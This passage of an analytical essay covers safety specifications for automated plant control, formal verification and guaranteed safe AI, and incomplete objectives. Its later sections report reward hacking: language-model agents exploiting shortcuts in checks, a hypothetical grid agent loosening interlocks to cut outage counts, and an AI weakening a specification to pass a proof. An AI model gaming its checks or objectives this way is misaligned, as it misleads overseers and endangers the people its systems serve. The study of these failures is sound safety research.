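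Sensors cause a less obvious version of this problem. In one case, the water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, and the sensor in the chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success. It was one if the chiller's sensor was wrong, but if the pipe's sensor was wrong, the water was actually at 47°F. And if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor without telling anyone, the same setpoint would make the water 2°F too warm until the controller adapted. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of similar systems, reports that learned cooling control has performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

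The knowledge needed for the list is also spread across several people. On the quiet evening with the unreliable chiller, one operator knew everything that mattered. Suppose instead that a technician knows about the trips, a Trane engineer knows about the two-hour rule and the building manager knows about the patients upstairs. An interviewer could question all three carefully and never hear that the second chiller should stay on, because that constraint follows from all three facts together and each person knows only one.

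Luo and colleagues found a simple case of this when they checked their data and saw that some sensors reported in different units from the constraints. If a cap of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 20°C passes even though it is too warm to be useful. The person who wrote the cap and the person who installed the sensor could both have done their jobs correctly. The team turned the data problems from the first site into a checklist, which made the second site much quicker, so some of this knowledge carries over from one plant to the next.

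Written records are scattered too. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe how to give a language model enough knowledge of a process plant to suggest ways of recovering from faults. That knowledge is spread across piping diagrams, control logic, interlock lists, operating limits and informal procedures. They consider collecting it and making it consistent the largest part of the work of deploying such a system, and they recommend treating this as work done once for each plant. Given how much changed at the chiller plants in three months, that looks optimistic unless someone is also responsible for keeping the collection up to date.

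### Working to rule

Employees sometimes protest by following every written rule exactly. This is called working to rule, and it can slow an organisation badly.

American air traffic controllers worked to rule in 1968. On 3 July Michael Rock, the president of their new union, announced "Operation Air Safety". According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post that reprints the official chronology of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Rock said that FAA supervisors were breaking the agency's own rules on the distance between aircraft to fit in more traffic, and that from then on members would "go by the procedures in the manual". On 19 July, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), 1,927 aircraft near New York were late taking off or landing, some by as much as three hours, and the delays spread to other major airports.

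According to the chronology, the union's slowdown worsened congestion caused mainly by an air traffic system that was too small for the summer's traffic. *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, an FAA history by Kraus and Hubbard, also mentions both rising demand and work slowdowns that summer. The 1,927 delays are therefore an upper limit on the effect of following the manual, and the true effect may have been much smaller.

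If Rock was right about the supervisors, the usual flow of traffic depended on people departing from the written rules, but those departures may still have been unwise. The manual set distances to prevent collisions, and controllers who squeezed aircraft closer together may have been reducing a safety margin without any visible consequence. An engineer who finds operators regularly breaking a limit faces the same uncertainty. The limit may be tighter than it needs to be, as Luo and colleagues decided about some of theirs, or the operators may have been lucky so far. Relaxing the limit to match what operators do is safe only if the limit was tighter than necessary.

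A machine whose limits come from the manual will always follow them exactly. The chiller controller reached a state in which its rules permitted no action, which human operators normally avoid by quietly bending one of the rules.

### Does every rule need another rule?

Some philosophers have argued that no list of rules, however long, is enough by itself for acting intelligently. Gilbert Ryle argued this in the 1940s, first in "Knowing How and Knowing That" and then in *The Concept of Mind*, against the view that acting intelligently means considering a rule and then carrying it out. He noted that people can apply a rule well or badly. A chess player, for example, can know all the maxims and still use them in the wrong positions. If applying a rule well required consulting a second rule, then applying the second rule well would require a third, and nobody could ever start. People do act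 intelligently, so at some point they must apply a rule without consulting another.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a related argument. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that this continues the same pattern. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may also interpret the explanation in an unexpected way. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot always require interpreting it, and that what counts as following it correctly depends on shared practice.

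Even simple plant rules are hard to specify fully. "Don't run a chiller at low load for long" leaves the reader to decide what "low" and "long" mean. "Not below 30% for more than ten minutes" is clearer, but somebody still has to decide which meter to use and whether two nine-minute spells a minute apart count as one.

A computer avoids the regress because it does not have to interpret the rule. It compares two numbers and acts on the result. It can do this only because a programmer has already answered the questions about the meter and the nine-minute spells, perhaps without noticing. The computer then applies the same answers in situations the programmer never considered, where a person might have stopped to ask what the rule was for.

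Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's conclusion in a 2001 paper, "Knowing How". They argued that the regress starts only if using knowledge always requires a separate act of considering it, which they denied. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door can turn it without first considering that fact. In their view, knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. A person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for them to ride. Somebody can learn such a fact from a book and still fall off, so they add that the cyclist has to grasp it in a practical manner. Critics reply that this practical grasp is just the ability that Ryle was talking about.

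People may be unable to write down their know-how even if Stanley and Williamson are right that it is knowledge of facts. A cyclist who says "this is the way to do it" while demonstrating states a fact that only someone watching can understand. The operator at the analogue panel could know in the same way when to ease off the knob, yet be unable to give an engineer a formula for it.

Ryle's argument concerns what a person needs to apply rules intelligently, so it does not show that any particular limit is impossible to specify. An engineer often needs only a mechanism that gives the right result in the cases that arise. The cap on the water temperature can work well even though nothing in the plant understands it. The argument also does not help to estimate how many limits are missing from a list of 83, or how serious the omissions are.

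When a rule turns out to be ambiguous, engineers can add a second rule to clarify it, but someone still has to decide how the second rule applies to a particular plant and its sensors. Engineers can look for mistakes in these decisions, and should record them along with the reasons for them. Otherwise, someone who later finds a limit inconvenient cannot tell whether it protects a patient, protects a pump or serves no purpose.

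## What does a proof of safety show if the specification is incomplete?

Once engineers have written down a plant's limits, they can try to prove that the controller will always keep the plant within them. A proof covers every situation described by its mathematical model of the plant, including those nobody has tested. This makes proof attractive for critical systems, where a dangerous situation may come up only once in ten years. But somebody still has to show that a result about the model holds for the real plant.

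### Connecting the machine to the world

The software requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson analysed this step in the 1990s. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the machine, which is the programmed computer, from its environment, the part of the world the machine is there to affect. A requirement is something the customer wants to be true in the environment, for instance that the gate at a railway crossing is down whenever a train is there. The computer cannot detect trains directly. It shares only certain signals with the outside world, such as the output of a track sensor and the switch on the gate motor. Jackson allows the computer's specification to mention only those signals, so domain assumptions have to connect them with the trains.

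Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write the connection as:

D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on the right is derivable from what is on the left. If the world is as D describes and the machine does what S describes, then R holds. Jackson stresses that the derivation may use no knowledge of the environment beyond D. A plant whose safety depends on something every operator knows but nobody has written down fails this test, even if it never has an accident.

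In Godfrey and colleagues' exercise on the crossing, the specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. This alone doesn't prove that the gate will be down in time, so they add two domain assumptions: the gate takes 10 seconds to come down, and trains travel slower than 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A train then needs more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, so the gate is down when it arrives.

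The argument can have a gap in any of its three parts, but only a gap in the specification makes the proof fail:

| Where the gap is | What happens at the crossing | Does the proof fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The gate starts to close only when the train is 150 metres away | Yes |
| Domain assumptions | An express travels at 25 metres per second and arrives after 8 seconds | No |
| Requirement | The gate comes down on time and traps a car on the tracks | No |

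When a proof fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three possible repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Only a stronger specification changes what the machine does. An engineer can also complete the proof by assuming that trains are slow, but this makes the crossing safer only if the railway then enforces a speed limit.

Contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. In the chiller trials, two sensors measuring the same water differed by 2°F. If an engineer assumed that both sensors were accurate and that the water was the same temperature at both, those assumptions would contradict the readings, and the engineer could use the contradiction to "prove" that the plant would never overheat.

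The evening with the unreliable chiller fits this scheme in two ways. The engineer could say that the requirement lacks a line about keeping a spare chiller running for the clinic, or that the proof relied on the false domain assumption that a running chiller keeps running. The second description gives the engineer a reason to ask the operator whether the proof's assumptions are true. An operator who cannot think of any more limits may still object at once to the sentence "a running chiller keeps running".

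According to Jackson, domain assumptions can have endless exceptions, just as plant rules do. The words used to state the assumptions can also be misleading. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson proposes writing down, for each basic term such as "shut", how somebody would recognise it in the world. He admits that these recognition rules are never perfect and asks only that they be good enough for the life of the system.

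### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

The aircraft's computers had to work out when it was on the ground. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and reverse thrust turns engine power against the direction of travel. Both help to stop an aircraft after landing and can be disastrous in flight, so the software kept them locked until its sensors indicated a landing. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives these conditions:

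| System | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears (at least 6,300 kg on each), or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Reverse thrust | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheel speed on both main landing gears above 0.8 V₀, where V₀ is a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

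For the spoilers, the three parts of the relation look roughly like this:

- **R:** the spoilers can extend when the aircraft is on the runway, and at no other time.
- **S:** the spoilers can extend when the sensors report compressed shock absorbers on both sides or fast wheels on both sides, and at no other time.
- **D:** the sensors report one of those two things when the aircraft is on the runway, and at no other time.

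R follows from D and S, and on an ordinary landing D becomes true almost immediately. At Warsaw it stayed false for nine seconds.

Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed. A shift in the wind then raised their speed to nearly 30 knots above normal. The control tower had reported a light wind from ahead and to one side, but at touchdown there was an 18-knot tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

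At that speed the wings were still holding up most of the aircraft. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated by how much. The last column below divides the load equally between the two main gears and ignores the nose wheel:

| Airspeed (knots) | Lift (tonnes) | Load on the wheels (tonnes) | Load per main gear (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 51.5 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
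| 149 | 49.5 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 143 | 45.6 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 136 | 41.2 | 17.6 | 8.8 |

Each gear had to carry 6.3 tonnes. Leyman calculates that the spoilers would have stayed locked for about four seconds even if the aircraft had landed level. But the crew had banked right to counter the crosswind they expected, so the left gear carried less than its share. The flight recorder registered the left gear's touchdown 1,525 metres along the runway, nine seconds after the right gear's.

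Wheel speed was supposed to be the other sign of a landing. But several millimetres of water covered the runway and three of the four main tyres were badly worn, so the tyres aquaplaned, sliding on the water instead of spinning up as they would have on a dry runway. The spoilers were fully out only after about 1,680 metres, and reverse thrust reached full power after about 1,900. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots.

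The pilot tried the brakes straight after the first contact and asked the other pilot for help when the brakes did not respond. A person in the cockpit could therefore tell that the aircraft had landed while the software's test for landing was still negative. The Main Commission thought, however, that the bounce of the right gear had given the crew the false impression that both gears were down.

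Godfrey and colleagues teach a simpler version of the accident, in which reverse thrust stayed locked because the wheels were not turning. According to the official conditions, reverse thrust depended on weight, not on whether the wheels were turning. An engineer who learned the simpler version might improve the wheel sensors and leave reverse thrust locked in a similar landing.

Leyman also calculated the stopping distance if single factors had been different, taking the available length as 2,830 metres. If one main gear and the nose wheel had been enough to unlock the systems, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,745 metres. With the logic unchanged but a lower airspeed, it would have stopped in about 2,700. Either change would have prevented the accident, although some of the inputs were educated guesses and a margin of 85 metres is small. Without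 aquaplaning, braking would have started sooner and the aircraft would have stopped in around 2,350 metres. The false assumption was therefore one of several necessary causes.

Harper argues in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* that the logic had no flaw. The software was right to wait, on this argument, because braking with the weight on one side could swerve an aircraft off the runway, and because the pilots could have taken off again. This is a reasonable defence of holding back the wheel brakes. It is weaker for the spoilers, because the software was waiting for weight that the spoilers would have supplied by pressing the aircraft onto its wheels. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later added logic to remove part of the lift immediately on touchdown, which suggests that the manufacturer also saw room for improvement.

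If Harper is right, the requirement should have made an exception for landings on one gear. If Leyman's alternative logic was better, the specification should have used different evidence of a landing. In either case the software evaluated its conditions correctly, and a proof that it always did so would have been valid.

### How often is the specification at fault?

*Out of Control*, first published by the UK Health and Safety Executive in 1995, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It attributed 44% of them mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 15% to operation and maintenance, and 21% to changes after commissioning. The 44% is only 15 incidents, so even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

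In 1993, Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a larger study of 387 software errors that testers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Programmers had presumably removed many simple coding mistakes before this testing, so the sample probably overstates the share of requirements problems among all errors, though it may fairly represent the errors that remain at that stage.

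Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements, though they give no count of accidents. They trace all the failures instead to requirements validation, the step that checks whether the safety requirements cover every hazard. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

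These figures should be read with some care, because "requirements" is partly a catch-all category. If software meets its specification and an aircraft still crashes, investigators can nearly always name something the requirements should have included. Aviation also checks its code slowly and at great expense, so few coding errors remain to cause accidents. Less careful industries have simpler failures, such as the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which Jackson cites as a case of relatively straightforward programming errors. Proofs about code could help a great deal with machines like that. Specifications are a leading source of serious faults, perhaps the largest, and their share grows as programmers make fewer coding errors.

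### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs to play a much larger part in controlling AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to put a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

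In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is D, the safety specification, despite its name, is R, and the AI system's behaviour takes the place of S. Suppose that an AI controller proposes to shut down a chiller at nine in the evening. The verifier would use the world model to predict the possible temperatures, and would approve the shutdown only if the chance of warm water reaching the clinic was small enough.

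Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide. Machine-learned simulators that nobody can inspect are near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. They rank safety specifications similarly, and the top level "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A list like the one for the chiller plants, with hand-written rules for a limited set of properties, is on the third level of seven.

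A world model doesn't have to be exact. It can give the water temperature as a range, such as 43°F to 47°F, and a proof that uses this range is sound as long as the temperature stays within it. If the range is wide, however, the verifier rejects many actions that would have been safe.

The model may also be wrong with some probability, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a controller that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least:

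(1 − ε)ⁿ

The chiller controller acted every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 97% for one day and almost zero for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year needs an ε of about one in ten million. The plant may do much better than the guaranteed minimum, since many errors in a model are harmless. But data from the plant cannot establish such a small ε. A three-month trial has about 26,000 steps. If the model is right at every step, and the steps are treated as independent, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that ε is below about one in 9,000. To support a smaller value, the engineers have to rely on physics or expert judgement.

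The calculation also covers only errors in the world model. If nobody told the engineers about the clinic, the controller can leave the patients without cooling even when ε is zero.

### The critics and the replies

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification in general and maintains a popular tool for testing software, but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that advocates of verification promise too much for AI. One objection is that even a small modern AI model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Advocates answer that the verifier needs to check only the actions the AI system proposes, not its parameters. This answer seems right for plant control. The chiller controller already discarded actions that its predictions ruled out, and a verifier could do the same with better predictions, however the AI system came up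 with the actions.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody now has to show that the model matches reality, and might do better to think directly about what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, and reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good reason to write a world model, but it applies only to the assumptions that people know they are making. At Warsaw, people already knew that the software used wheel speed as a sign of landing. The difficulty was noticing in advance that a fast landing on a wet runway could defeat both signs at once.

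They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Even if that is true, a far less capable plant controller can kill people because its model leaves something out. And people may not be able to read and check an accurate model inside an AI system.

Other sceptics point out that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that drones and gene synthesisers do not come with proofs that they will never hurt anyone. Gene synthesis became a test case. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a piece of DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Advocates replied that a machine could instead check each order against a list of sequences that a safety board had approved. Proving that the machine makes only listed sequences is feasible because the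 proof does not have to show that they are harmless. The board has to judge that, so safety still depends on its judgement. Plant engineers make the same substitution when they specify "the water is at or below 45°F" instead of "the patients are comfortable".

A related objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the installed machine matches the one described in the proof. Cryptographic checks can confirm that the software is the verified version, but they cannot detect scale building up in a chiller or a technician recalibrating a sensor. A physical plant would therefore need regular inspections to check that the proof still applies.

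Advocates also propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller when the readings differ from the world model. A guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if something checks them, so it seems unfair of one critic to call this an excellent idea that would be pointless if the guarantee were real. At Warsaw, the radio altimeter read at or near zero throughout the nine seconds in which the other sensors indicated that the aircraft had not landed. A monitor could have detected the conflict, but someone would have had to decide beforehand which sensor to trust. Monitoring helps much less with a missing requirement, because the readings can match the model while the controller does something that nobody thought to forbid.

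Finally, Hatfield-Dodds objects to proposals to use AI only for writing verified software, in place of more general AI. Such software would often perform worse than machine learning, and anyone could turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop. These are serious problems for a plan that depends on every AI developer taking part, but they matter less to the owner of a power station, who can insist on verified software whatever other companies do.

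Advocates of guaranteed safe AI concede that it suits fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids, better than open-ended ones such as conversation. Cooling plants and power stations should therefore be among the easier cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism applies to these too. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers three: modelling the environment, stating the safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall argument that the system is safe, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. Advocates could add these steps, and perhaps some take them for granted, but the omission matters because hazard analysis is where an engineer would ask what happens if an aircraft lands fast, on one gear, in the rain.

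### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since 2024. ARIA originally set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

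In November 2025, when ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, it cancelled that part of the plan. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would probably have chosen no team. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's funding. The programme turned instead to building tools that such models could use, for a wider range of problems. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

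Its next director, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million has moved from training AI to these tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The initial focus is cybersecurity, where formal methods have a good record. An earlier American programme used seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), on real machines including a manned helicopter, and it withstood sustained attacks by security testers. This is a success for proof, and it helps that a microkernel's environment consists largely of other software and a processor, which people designed to behave predictably.

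Ammann expects that as machines produce more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and check carefully. The plan therefore includes tools for people and AI to write specifications together, moving back and forth between what somebody means and a formal statement of it. Some should help people express requirements that are tacit, incomplete or spread among several people. Others should show reviewers unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann describes these as capabilities to develop and reports no results yet. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

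### If proofs become cheap

Aviation gives some idea of what happens when verification is no longer the weak point. The industry reached that position through slow, expensive checking, and if Bloomfield and Rushby are right, its remaining accidents come from flawed requirements. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically risen steeply with system size, which is why few industries have relied on it. If AI greatly reduces that effort, other industries could reach aviation's position sooner, and more of the remaining work would be deciding what to require and what to assume.

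Proofs that took little time and effort would also make some of that work easier. An engineer could remove the domain assumptions one at a time and see which ones the proof needs. At the crossing, removing the assumption about speed would produce a counterexample, such as a train at 25 metres per second that arrives before the gate is down. A signaller who would never have thought to mention train speeds might then point out that the morning express is even faster. A prover can generate many such cases. The engineer could also repeat the proof whenever a technician replaced a sensor or changed a setting, which is rarely practical when a proof takes months.

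An AI system that has to deliver a proof could weaken the requirement or add a convenient assumption. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, since the program has to be correct in every case. That is true as long as somebody else controls the specification. If the AI system can edit it, a person has to review each change. A chiller plant's specification is short enough for this to be realistic, but the reviewer could still easily overlook a missing line.

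Counterexamples have a similar limit, because a prover can vary only what the model contains. It can check every outdoor temperature and every combination of running chillers, but it won't produce a case in which one chiller has already tripped twice that week unless the model has a variable for recent trips. Someone who knows why trips matter has to add that variable.

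## What happens when an optimiser pursues an incomplete objective?

An omission from a specification may do no harm for years while people run the plant. Operators told to save electricity may still keep a second chiller running for the clinic, because they have always worked that way. An optimiser, however, compares actions only by their scores, so if wear on a machine does not affect the score, it will trade any amount of wear for a slightly smaller electricity bill.

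An AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI.

### A plant with ten hours

Suppose that a small plant has ten hours a day to divide between production, x, and maintenance, m. To its owner, a day is worth

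ln x + ln m

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so the first hour of maintenance matters far more than the seventh. The controller's objective counts only x, perhaps because the plant has a meter for production and none for maintenance.

| Production (hours) | Maintenance (hours) | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
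| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

If the plant starts with three hours of production, the optimiser at first does what the owner wants. The true value to the owner peaks at five hours, and by seven hours the whole gain is gone. Near the end, a tenfold cut in maintenance adds about five minutes of production but lowers the true value by 2.29. Each further tenfold cut lowers it by about another 2.3, so the loss can grow without limit.

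An operator who never lets maintenance drop below three hours could pursue the same objective and never bring the value below 3.04. The habit makes up for the term missing from the objective, so nobody has a reason to notice the omission.

AI researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the score is wrong from cases where the designers left a constraint implicit, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, the owner of the toy plant could fix the problem by adding maintenance to the objective or by requiring at least three hours of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples closer to real equipment, such as a network controller that carries more traffic by breaking limits on delay and a drone that earns reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

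### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with employees and contractors, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Objectives for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons. Some gaps are deliberate, since people often expect to renegotiate a contract, or revise an objective, once they know more.

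Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker paid for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. They attribute the difference to the contract's implied terms. The worker knows that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. Many of an operator's unstated constraints are also implied terms. No contract mentions keeping a chiller in reserve for the patients, but an operator who let the clinic overheat would expect to be held responsible.

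People exploit gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a car repair shop that paid its mechanics for completed repairs, so they misled customers about what needed repairing. Operators on a large production bonus might neglect maintenance, so how an operator compares with an optimiser depends partly on how the owner pays the operator.

When an employer can measure only part of a job, economists often recommend a weaker reward for that part. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of paying by test results, so that they do not neglect the rest of their work. This works because teachers have other motives, which an optimiser with a single objective lacks. If the toy plant's owner cuts the reward for production to a tenth, the optimiser still scores highest by spending ten hours on production. A weaker reward changes its choice only if the objective also includes a term for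 maintenance, even a rough one.

### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that what happens in the toy plant is general under certain conditions. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Physical limits force trade-offs between them. The stated objective rises with the attributes it mentions, but omits at least one. Their theorem then runs roughly as follows:

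*Suppose that, for every value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Then fully optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually brings the true value down to u or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.*

A compact set is bounded and includes its own edges. Here, compactness loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The toy plant fits exactly if its two attributes are ln x and ln m, which can fall without limit.

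The proof starts with the feasible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them scores highest on the stated objective. In the toy plant with u = 3, that state has about 7.2 hours of production. Moving a little time from maintenance to production raises the score. The old state had the highest score of any worth at least 3, so the new one must be worth less than 3. An optimiser that keeps raising its score eventually passes 7.2 hours, and every state beyond that point is worth less than 3. The same argument works for any u. With u = 0, the threshold is about 9.9 hours.

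Real plants may not meet all the conditions:

- **The omitted attribute may have a floor.** If an interlock guarantees three hours of maintenance, the value cannot fall below 3.04. Losses at a real plant are never literally unlimited, though the worst possible outcome may include deaths.
- **The stated objective may already reflect the omitted attribute.** If neglected machines break down, output might be proportional to x times m. Maximising output alone then leads to five hours of each, which is the best split. However, the controller has to count output over a long enough period to include the breakdowns.
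- **The attributes may be substitutes.** If a day were worth x + m, every split would be worth 10 and leaving out maintenance would do no harm. Compactness rules this case out.
- **The controller may have little reach.** The theorem assumes that the optimiser can push its score as high as physics allows. The chiller controller had twelve settings, all within bounds, and could not cancel a technician's visit.

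The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective, and it does not specify how quickly the harm occurs. It applies best to a controller that has wide powers and pursues a short-term objective at a plant where the effects of neglect take a long time to show.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI system to make a fixed objective safe. They prove a lower bound:

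information needed ≥ D / p

D measures, in bits, how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least half a megabyte of information about what people want. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is half a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive.

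This bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that this would hardly help with an AI system that writes and runs a company's software. Grouping should help much more at a chiller plant. "The water stays below 45°F all evening" describes a huge group of outcomes, and the controller can nearly always reach one of them, so p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. This removes one reason to think a safe objective is impossible for the plant, though an objective like this may still be unsafe.

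The bound matters more when a system has broader powers. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software and whose objective is based on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, in effect removing the interlocks. This reduces the number of outages but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

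### Experiments with flawed objectives

The best-known early experiments are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers trained controllers on four simulated tasks: managing road traffic, setting COVID restrictions, controlling blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed objectives for these tasks. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights, others used the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then made the controllers more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

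With five of the nine objectives, the true score fell as the stated score rose. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one simulation, a controller drove a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the stated objective was a high average speed. Controllers with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

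In most of the simulations, the stated and true scores were positively correlated, even for controllers that exploited the difference between them. An objective that matched the owner's wishes well in past records can therefore still fail when an optimiser pursues it.

The other four flawed objectives did no such harm. In the video game, when the pilot was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also raised the ordinary score because they flew better. One of the five failures is also a failure only for some patients. Larger networks kept a simulated diabetic healthier but at greater expense, and Pan and colleagues scored this from the viewpoint of a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment.

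Newer evidence comes mostly from language models working as agents on programming and other computer tasks. Developers train these models by rewarding work that passes automatic checks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the checks cover only part of what the developers want, so training reinforces any work that passes them, whether or not it is a real solution.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Depending on the model, between 0% and 13.9% of runs exploited a shortcut. Two DeepSeek models had the same design and initial training, but the one whose later training relied mainly on reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Other parts of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the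 whole gap. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut exploits by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

Models that almost never exploited shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which gives a plant owner reason not to judge a controller by its record under easy conditions. Training can also lead models to exploit shortcuts on tasks they are able to do properly. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that could solve number puzzles honestly stopped doing so once training rewarded an easier exploit.

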